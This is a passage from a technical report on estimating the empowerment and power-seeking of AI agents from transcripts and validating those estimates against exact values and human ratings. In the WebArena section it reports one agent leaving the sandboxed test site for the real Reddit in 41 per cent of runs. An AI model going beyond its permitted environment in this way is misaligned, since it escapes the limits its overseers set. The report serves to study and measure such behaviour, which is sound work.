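In the first row, the difference is between about 160 distinguishable skills and 5. The learned model predicts a compressed version of the next state, and its training does not ensure that different states have different compressed versions. Outcomes the agent could have told apart may therefore become identical, and nothing directs a search based on the model toward skills that lead to them.

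A learned model can do much better than this. Levy and colleagues' own method also uses compressed states but trains the model to keep the outcomes of different skills apart. It reached 9.4 bits in the four rooms and 12.4 with the object. The 9.4 bits is higher than the true simulator's result, which is possible because each figure measures only the skills its method found, not the most any method could find.

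Averaging outcomes can also hide control. Belikov explains that if the agent can land in one of two separate places, a model that predicts a single bell curve will centre it between them. Suppose one action leads to position −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another leads to −3 or +3 with equal probability. The action can always be identified from the position, so the choice between them can carry 1 bit. But both actions have an average outcome of 0, so a model that predicts only the average, with the same spread for every action, estimates empowerment as 0 bits.

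Leaving out the randomness can have the opposite effect. In one experiment, Jung and colleagues used only the mean of the learned model's prediction and ignored the predicted noise, for simplicity. A model of a website that always predicts the most likely next page also ignores randomness. At N, where chance selects the next page, chance also determines which page most often follows each link in the records. With probability 21/32, however many records there are, this page is different for each of the three links, and the model then gives 1.58 bits instead of 0.

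Potential empowerment includes the full gain from such mistakes, as it did with the invented "override" action. Suppose 100 plans all lead to the same page, but the model wrongly predicts a separate new page for two of them. If the agent picks a plan uniformly at random, the estimate is 0.16 bits. The maximum is 1.58 bits, reached by choosing each of the two mispredicted plans a third of the time. Levy and colleagues address a related problem in their method, where the model used to search for skills can score better by predicting different outcomes for skills that actually end in the same state. They therefore train a second model only to match observed outcomes, and use it to decide how wide a range of skills to keep.

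A model's predictions may also be uncertain because there is little data. Salge and colleagues point out that this uncertainty lowers the empowerment estimate just as real randomness does, and that the two are hard to tell apart. For example, an administrator panel could get a low estimate because few recorded agents opened it. Collecting more data there would help separate the two, because uncertainty from a lack of data should shrink while real randomness remains.

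The best test for invented control is to carry out the plans. Suppose a model estimates empowerment at 3 bits because it predicts that eight plans lead to eight different pages. The evaluator repeatedly picks one of the plans at random, runs it on a copy of the website from the same starting state, and checks whether the agent reaches the predicted page. If half of the runs reach it and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven pages, the real information is 0.60 bits. With 90 per cent success, it is 2.25 bits.

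This test can't find plans that the model missed. To look for hidden control, the evaluator can run some actions that the model treats as equivalent and compare the results. In the example with positions −3, −1, +1 and +3, a few runs of each action would show the difference.

### Varied outcomes that achieve nothing

Some high estimates are correct but misleading as measures of capability. In τ-bench's airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for the smallest Qwen model to 0.71 and 0.74 for the larger ones. In the retail tasks, it fell with model size. Song and colleagues found that the smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages.

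Suppose an agent looks up one of 16 made-up order numbers, chosen at random, and the error message repeats the number. The call carries 4 bits about the next message, although the shop's records don't change. If the message disappears after one step and γ = 0.9, the call still carries 0.4 bits about the later observation. An agent that always looks up the right order scores 0, because its action never varies.

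This explanation is plausible, but the reversal itself is weak evidence. Each model passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the 115 retail tasks, or about three to eight tasks, which is too few to establish which model is best. As with the airline tasks, three models could also fall in this order by chance. An evaluator could test the explanation directly by replacing every error message with the word "error" and estimating again, or by using the shop's database as the state. If the smaller models still scored higher, the cause would have to be something other than the error messages.

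Conversation can inflate an empowerment score in the same way. Belikov describes two agents that send each other arbitrary messages. If the second agent's reply depends predictably on the first agent's message, the first can score log₂ M bits with M possible messages without achieving anything. A customer service agent that asks random questions and gets matching answers would also score well.

Qwen2.5-32B's result on WebArena's copy of Reddit is harder to classify. The model did badly on the tasks there, but its empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. It left the test site for outside addresses in 43 of its 106 runs (41 per cent), more than twice the rate of any other model. Of these visits, 57 per cent were to the real Reddit, 21 per cent to a blank browser page and 18 per cent to Reddit's help site. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" but attribute it to confusion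 between the copy and the real website.

Their paper interprets the visits to outside sites in two ways. It first says that they "artificially inflate" the estimates, and later describes them as "genuine but task-irrelevant control". The second is closer to the definition, because the agent controls which page the browser shows by choosing the address, whether or not it understands where it is.

Part of the score could still be an artefact, because real Reddit pages change constantly and, in a small sample, these changes can look like effects of the agent's actions. Shuffling the actions would show how large the artefact is. The evaluator can also merge all outside pages into one state called "left the site" and estimate again. If the estimate falls, differences between outside pages contributed to the original score. The choice between staying and leaving would still count, as it should.

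The visits to outside sites are a distraction if an evaluator wants to know how well the agent does its forum tasks. They may be the most important finding if the question is what the agent can affect, since an agent on the live internet could do things that are impossible on the test site. It is better to report steps on and off the site separately than to delete these runs and hide that finding. The retail case is different, because an invalid call changes the text of a message but gives the agent no new way to affect the shop.

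### Hidden common causes

Suppose a web shop's server is overloaded half of the time, and every order placed during an overload fails. The agent clicks "refresh" if a page loads slowly and "continue" if it loads quickly. If the transcripts leave out the loading times, the estimate is 1 bit because the click perfectly predicts whether the order fails, even though the agent has no influence on that. More data would not correct the estimate, and the estimate would easily pass the shuffle test because the click and the failure are associated.

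Empowerment measures an agent's influence, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that calculating it requires a causal model of how the agent's actions affect what it later senses. Transcripts show only which actions and outcomes occurred together, which is not enough to establish influence.

The agent's goal is often the common cause, as in the earlier example of an agent with a lasting preference for one of two tabs. If an evaluator chose the agent's first click at random and the agent then went back to its preferred tab, the click would carry only 0.007 bits with γ = 0.9, instead of a full bit. The agent's memory can also be a common cause. An agent that remembers a failed payment may avoid the checkout now and contact customer support later, although the first does not cause the second.

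The prompt text can link an action to the later observation more directly. In WebArena, each prompt shows the agent's objective and its previous action alongside the page. If the previous action stays in the later observation, the effect is the same as when R's final page repeats the button's name. With three equally likely buttons and γ = 0.9, that line alone adds 0.16 bits. The objective causes a similar error if it appears in the later observation but not in the starting one, because an action that reveals the goal then helps predict that text. The evaluator should remove both before estimating empowerment.

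To test for a common cause, the evaluator can intervene on the action:

1. Save the website and the agent's memory at the state of interest.
2. Draw an action at random, with the same probabilities as in the agent's recorded behaviour.
3. Carry out that action instead of the agent's own choice, then let the agent continue.
4. Restore the saved state and repeat, then estimate the mutual information from these runs.

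To test the overloaded shop, the evaluator would save it at several times, so that some saved states include an overload. Clicks chosen at random would then be unrelated to the overload, and the estimate would fall from 1 bit to about 0. The small-sample error is only 0.007 bits with two actions, two outcomes and 100 runs. Methods in which the agent draws a skill at random before acting already have the protection that random choice provides.

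The intervention can itself change the agent's behaviour. A language model agent may notice that its previous action does not match its reasoning and try to undo the action. To make this less likely, the evaluator can ask the model for several responses to the same prompt, choose one at random, and use both its action and its reasoning.

This works because, when a language model agent is given exactly the same prompt each time, its responses vary only because of the random numbers used to pick tokens. A hidden cause can affect the agent's action only through the prompt, so it cannot explain differences between responses to the same prompt. Repeated runs from one saved prompt are therefore a randomised experiment, even without forcing any action. However, they reveal little about an agent that almost always gives the same response. The evaluator then has to force some of the alternatives,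 which shows what those actions could do rather than how much the agent's usual choices matter.

If only old transcripts are available, the evaluator can compare runs with the same goal and a similar history. A large fall in the estimate suggests that the goal or history caused much of the association, but it could also mean that the agent's actions vary little once its goal is known. The comparison also can't detect causes missing from the transcripts.

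### Which test to use

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate falls as data is added | Small-sample error, often made worse by irrelevant details | Shuffle the actions within each starting state and estimate again |
| The estimate is high where outcomes seem random | The model leaves out randomness or predicts impossible outcomes | Draw the model's plans at random and carry them out |
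| The estimate is low where the agent seems to have many options | The model averages over outcomes, merges them or has too little data | Try actions that the model treats as equivalent, and collect more data |
| Weak agents score higher than capable ones | Varied error messages or replies | Give all errors the same text, or use the underlying records as the state |
| The score is high but the agent fails its tasks | Control over something outside the task | Report steps outside the task separately, then merge the outside states |
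| The estimate falls when the prompt's list of past actions is removed | The later observation repeats the action | Remove the repeated text from every observation |
| The estimate passes the shuffle test, but the action has no obvious effect | The goal, the agent's memory or a hidden condition affects both action and outcome | Choose the action at random from a saved state |

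## Checking estimates against exact values and human judgments

An estimator can pass every test in the previous section and still be wrong, because each test checks for only one kind of error. An evaluator should therefore also compare the estimates with answers from another source. It makes sense to start with cases where the right answer is certain and end with human judgments, which are the least certain but the closest to what most people mean by power.

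### Agreement in small worlds

Song and colleagues compared EELMA with direct estimation in three five-by-five grid worlds and in the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. The two methods' estimates for individual states had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical ordering of the states.

A high rank correlation can hide large errors. Suppose four states have exact values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 bits, and two estimators give these results:

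| Estimator | Estimates (bits) | Rank correlation | Mean (exact: 0.50) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40, 0.80, 1.20, 1.60 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The first estimator doubles every value but ranks the states correctly. The second has the correct mean and less than half the error of the first, but it reverses the ranking. An evaluator needs the correct ranking to tell which page offers more control, and the correct level to compare an estimate with a theoretical maximum or an alarm threshold. The average error shows how large a difference between two states must be to be meaningful. A validation should therefore report the accuracy of the ranking, the accuracy of the level, and the average error.

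With uniform wording, EELMA's mean was 0.149 bits in the grid world, compared with 0.134 from direct estimation. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was 0.223 compared with 0.295. So the level was about 11 per cent too high in one game and 24 per cent too low in the other. The root-mean-square errors of 0.056 and 0.158 bits are about half of the direct means. EELMA seems good at picking out the states with high effective empowerment, but a difference of 0.1 bits between two arrangements of disks could easily be an error. (Its results for the paraphrased Tower of Hanoi contradict each other, so they can't be used here.)

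Direct estimation has errors too, because it counts transitions in a limited number of recorded runs. If 800 runs of the Tower of Hanoi last ten steps each, each of the 81 arrangements gets about 100 visits. With three actions and 20 possible later arrangements, the formula for small-sample error gives 0.28 bits, almost as much as the direct mean itself. Pooling arrangements that differ only in the order of the rods would reduce this error, because it leaves only 14 distinct patterns. Part of the gap between 0.223 and 0.295 could still come from the direct estimate rather than from EELMA.

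Both methods also learn from the agent's recorded behaviour. If the agent's goal makes an action look more influential than it is, both estimates will be too high and will still agree.

A scripted agent with known action probabilities avoids the counting error. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the script, and T(a) the probabilities of the next state after action a. The probabilities of the later state are then

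F(a) = (1 − γ) × [T(a) + γ T(a)P + γ² T(a)P² + …]

A program can calculate the exact mutual information from F(a) and the script's action probabilities. For the agent that chooses between two tabs by tossing a coin, this gives 0.19 bits with γ = 0.5 and 0.007 bits with γ = 0.9. The evaluator can record the scripted agent's runs as text, give them to EELMA and check whether its estimates match these values.

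Even perfect agreement with direct estimation would validate EELMA only as an estimator of effective empowerment. If an agent always follows the same link at L, the page with three working links, both methods should give 0 bits, although potential empowerment there is 1.58 bits and POWER is 0.75. Checking an estimator of potential empowerment requires a reference value from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and checking an estimator of POWER requires one from computing optimal values in the same world for many reward functions.

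### Larger worlds with known answers

An estimator that works with 81 states may fail with 100,000. Song and colleagues varied the number of boxes and disks to compare agents with a theoretical maximum. But their published agreement figures come from one grid size and one number of disks, so the figures don't show where agreement starts to fail.

Estimates can be checked in worlds that can grow while the exact answer stays known, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In the earlier result, a perfect player's first move from a single stack carries exactly 1 bit. This holds for any number of disks, so the correct answer is the same for 3 disks, which have 27 arrangements, and for 10 disks, which have 59,049.

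Another example is a website with many sections, each with its own page like L, which has three links to three final pages that belong only to that section. If an agent visits all sections equally often and clicks at random, its effective empowerment is 1.58 bits, however many sections there are. The table shows the average estimate that the corrected version of EELMA, which subtracts one InfoNCE estimate from another, would give with perfectly trained networks and a batch of 256.

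| Sections | Final pages | Exact value (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.58 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.58 | 0.16 |

The agent has the same control in every row, but on the largest site the estimate misses nine tenths of it. Both InfoNCE estimates there are close to their ceiling of 8 bits, so they can differ by almost nothing. An evaluator who tested only the first two sizes would have no reason to suspect this underestimate. A larger batch corrects it. The average estimate depends mainly on the batch size divided by the number of sections, so a site with 1,000 sections needs a batch of about 2,560 to get back to 0.94 bits.

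Real networks will do worse than these perfect ones, because a larger site also leaves less data for each page. The evaluator should increase the size of the site until the estimate clearly differs from the exact value, and then report that size with the result. If a real website is much larger, agreement in small worlds is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate there.

### Planted changes

On a real website the exact value is unknown, but an evaluator can still change something and check whether the estimate moves in the right direction. The table shows some changes to L and their exact effects.

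| Change to L | Potential empowerment (bits) | POWER | Reachable-state count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Remove the permission to open one final page | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Add a key that opens a fourth final page | 2.00 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Add a second button for an existing link | 1.58 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Make every link open one of the three pages at random | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |

The fourth row is meant to catch estimators that react to any change, and the last row those that count variety as control. Rewording every page is another change that should not affect the estimate.

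A password is a harder case because an agent that can type any text can already type the right password. Printing it on the page does not change potential empowerment or POWER, since both assume the best use of every action. But it lets an agent that didn't know the password achieve more, so it should raise the version of POWER that uses the agent's own policy for each goal. If an evaluator's estimate of ordinary POWER goes up when the password appears, the estimate depends on the planner's knowledge.

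Effective empowerment can move in the opposite direction from potential empowerment. The agent that follows one link at L 99 per cent of the time has an effective empowerment of 0.09 bits. If the evaluator removes that link and the agent then chooses evenly between the other two, its effective empowerment rises to 1 bit, although it has lost an option. The evaluator can therefore predict whether a planted change will raise or lower effective empowerment only if they know how the agent will respond, as with a scripted agent.

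Song and colleagues' three grids come close to such a test. In the first, immovable boxes confine the agent to two squares. The second has an open route between the boxes, and in the third the agent can move the boxes that enclose it. Both EELMA's estimates and the direct estimates rose from the first grid to the third. In the login experiment, valid credentials scored higher than invalid ones, as expected, but the experiment compared actions within one environment and did not change what the agent could access.

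An evaluator might plant 20 changes, half of which should raise the estimate and half lower it. The person who runs the estimator should not know which are which. Guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2 per cent of the time, so 15 correct directions would be good evidence that the estimator detects real changes. The evaluator should separately check that changes expected to have no effect move the estimate no more than repeating the measurement does.

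### How people perceive and use control

The last check compares the estimates with human judgments. Several experiments have studied whether people notice control and whether they want it, though few included direct questions about power.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to discover up to 720 others. The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of distinct elements it can help to make. For example, "human" can help to make 83 elements, and "alien" only one. This measure is closer to a one-step reachable-state count than to mutual information.

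Players can't see these numbers in the game, so Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to predict from the words which combinations would work and what they would produce. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random available one. Empowerment described the choices better than uncertainty, the tendency to try rarely used elements (regression coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22, respectively). Players were also more likely to continue after discovering empowering elements.

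Part of this effect may come from players avoiding combinations that would fail. Another analysis compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. Empowerment still had an effect, but the coefficient was just 0.08. That analysis used the game's true rules instead of the networks' predictions, so the two coefficients aren't strictly comparable.

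Brändle and colleagues also paid about 100 people to play a similar game, and another 98 to play a version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30 in the first game, but players of the second showed no sign of seeking it. People seem to use their knowledge of the world to judge what an object makes possible. A study of human judgments should therefore use situations that people understand rather than abstract diagrams.

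In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three on-screen machines that turn stars into other stars. The machines happen to correspond to the states L, R and N. In one machine, each slot produced stars of a different size. In another, every slot produced the same size, and in the third, the size was random. The participants then chose one machine to keep for work, which meant making new things, and one to keep for play.

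| Machine | Similar state | Potential empowerment | Work: children | Work: adults | Play: children | Play: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each slot has its own size | L | 1.58 bits | 49% | 75% | 31% | 59% |
| All slots give the same size | R | 0 bits | 31% | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| The size is random | N | 0 bits | 20% | 7% | 35% | 20% |

(Some of these percentages come from the paper's test statistics. The paper prints 66.7 per cent for adults who chose the random machine for work, which must be a misprint for 6.67.)

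Both groups chose the machine with the highest empowerment most often for work, but the children had no clear favourite for play. Which machine people want to keep therefore depends on the purpose, so it isn't a direct measure of which one gives them more control. Yiu and colleagues call the second machine "purely controllable", although its empowerment is 0 because the choice of slot makes no difference to its predictable result. Raters may also use "controllable" to mean predictable.

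In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) tested a measure that equals mutual information when all actions are equally likely. They asked 24 students to choose between gambling rooms with two slot machines each. In one kind of room, both machines had the same chances of producing each colour of token. In the other, each machine gave a different colour 70 per cent of the time, and both gave a third colour the other 30 per cent. The mutual information was 0 bits in the first kind of room and 0.7 bits in the second. When expected winnings were equal, the students preferred the second kind.

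When the room with 0 bits had the higher expected payout ($2.30 versus $1.95, in imaginary money), the students showed no clear preference. The rooms with 0.7 bits also offered three colours instead of two, so the students may have liked the variety. Mistry and Liljeholm tried to separate variety from control in a second experiment, in which a computer sometimes chose for the participants. They conclude that flexible control may be valuable in itself.

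These experiments measured choices, but other studies have asked people directly how much control they have. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people shared control of one virtual body, with each person's share ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. After each trial, they answered the question "How much did you feel in control?" The true share explained 66 to 83 per cent of the variation in the ratings, depending on the task. So people can give useful answers to a plainly worded question about control, at least when it concerns their own movements.

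People judge control much less accurately when the situation is less clear. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, participants had to work out whether they or someone else controlled the outcome, and were right only 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* adds that perceived control can differ from actual control depending on how people explain their successes and failures. Raters who know that an agent succeeded may therefore overestimate the control it had.

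### What the MACHIAVELLI labels measure

Before collecting ratings, an evaluator might look for labels that already exist. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Pan and colleagues had a language model label what happens in the scenes and used human annotations only to check the quality of a small sample. Agreement with these labels is therefore not the same as agreement with people. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain that the benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world, and adds up four kinds of it:

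Labelled power = the mean, over runs, of Σ (physical energy + money + influence on others' well-being + social influence)

The score sums the labels for every scene in a run, so it reflects how much energy, money and influence is involved in what happens, not how many options the agent has afterwards. A character who quietly obtains a master key and never uses it could have a low score but high potential empowerment. Longer runs also tend to have higher totals, so an evaluator should compare scores per scene.

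Some individual labels are puzzling. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automated detector of AI misbehaviour, gives an example with two options, where the power label is on finding a quiet place for a nap rather than on pretending to be a rich person on a guest list.

The games are still useful because every scene has a list of choices, so a program can explore what each choice makes possible later. An evaluator could compare the labels with EELMA's scores for single actions, since both describe what an action does. A low correlation with POWER would be hard to interpret because the labels were not designed to measure the value of a situation for many goals.

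### A study with human raters

A short search of two research databases found no study that compares a formal estimate of power with people's ratings of it, though a longer search might. The closest result is a validation experiment by Brändle and colleagues, who report that their model's predictions matched people's intuitions about the game, but those intuitions were about combining elements rather than about power.

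A direct comparison would not be difficult to run. An evaluator could prepare about 60 pairs of situations, such as the same shop account with and without permission to issue refunds. The two situations in each pair should differ in only one respect, and the set should include differences in the number of options, their reliability, access to new pages and irrelevant details. Raters should be able to click through working copies of both situations, because the estimator also has information about what each action does. They should not see what any agent did there or whether it succeeded.

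Questions for human raters should avoid the words "power", "control" and "empowerment". To test POWER, the evaluator could ask, "People come here wanting many different things. In which situation could more of them get what they want?" To test potential empowerment, the evaluator could ask, "In which situation does it make more difference what you choose to do?" Each rater should answer only one of the two questions. States A and B from the section on choosing the quantity would make a good pair to compare, since A has more potential empowerment and B has more POWER. If raters understand the questions, a larger share should choose A for the second question than for the first.

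Asking people which situation they would prefer is less suitable, because their answers would partly measure their attitudes to risk. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* reports that people's motivation to choose depends on those attitudes and on how controllable the environment is.

The table shows six pairs of situations, with invented answers from 20 raters to the question about what people want. In each pair, the first situation has at least as much POWER as the second.

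| Pair | Difference in POWER | Raters who chose the first | Rank by POWER | Rank by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten links or one | 0.41 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Three links or one | 0.25 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Two links or one | 0.17 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Three links or two | 0.08 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| B or A | 0.03 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| N or R | 0 | 17 | 6 | 2 |

The differences between the ranks are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 20. With n pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is

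1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43

The two orders would match perfectly without the last pair, in which the raters preferred the page that leads to eight random destinations, although nobody can choose among them. Ranking the pairs by the difference in potential empowerment gives a correlation of 0.66, while ranking them by the difference in reachable states gives 0.94. The raters seem to have counted the possible outcomes, but six pairs are far too few to be confident of this. With six pairs, a correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 0.25 with 60 pairs.

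The evaluator should also report in how many pairs most raters chose the situation with the higher estimate, because the correlation changes if the situations in some pairs are swapped. In the table, most raters did so in four of the five pairs with a difference in POWER. The evaluator should show raters the two situations in each pair in random order.

No estimate can match the ratings perfectly if the raters disagree with one another. To find the maximum correlation to expect, the evaluator randomly divides the raters into two groups and correlates the groups' answers across the pairs. Suppose the result is 0.60. Each group has only half of the raters, so the reliability of the full set is higher, at about 2 × 0.60/(1 + 0.60) = 0.75. A perfect estimate would be expected to correlate with the ratings at roughly the square root of this, or 0.87. An estimate that correlates at 0.70 would then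 have reached about 80 per cent of the maximum. If the maximum is only 0.3, the question or the situations are probably unclear, and the evaluator can learn little about the estimate from the study.

### When the estimate and the raters disagree

When the estimates and the raters disagree, the evaluator can look for the error by starting with the pairs where they differ most and trying the actions in both situations. If the estimate depends on an option that turns out not to exist, or misses one that does, the estimator is wrong. If raters change their answers once they have tried the actions, their first answers were probably mistaken. We would expect this with N, where it takes several attempts to notice that the links have no reliable effect. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* notes that in tests of perception, people tend to have less insight into their judgments that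 something is absent than into their judgments that it is present, and suggests that the same may apply to control. The study should therefore include many situations where the choices make no difference.

Sometimes an estimate and a human judgment differ because they measure different things, and both are correct. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that POWER can be high in a state that brings rewards whatever the agent does. Raters who think of power as influence would reasonably rank that state low. Similarly, potential empowerment ranks a page with ten ways to sort reviews above a page where the only choice is whether to delete a company's records, but most raters would probably reverse that order. More data or a better network would not remove such a disagreement. The evaluator has to decide whether to use another quantity or to draw the reward functions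 from goals that people care about.

An estimator and a human rater can also agree and both be wrong. If the buttons on a page display different messages but otherwise do the same thing, an estimator that compares texts and a rater who glances at the screen may both conclude that the choice matters. The pairs should therefore include some of the planted changes with known answers, so that the evaluator can check both the estimates and the ratings against those answers.
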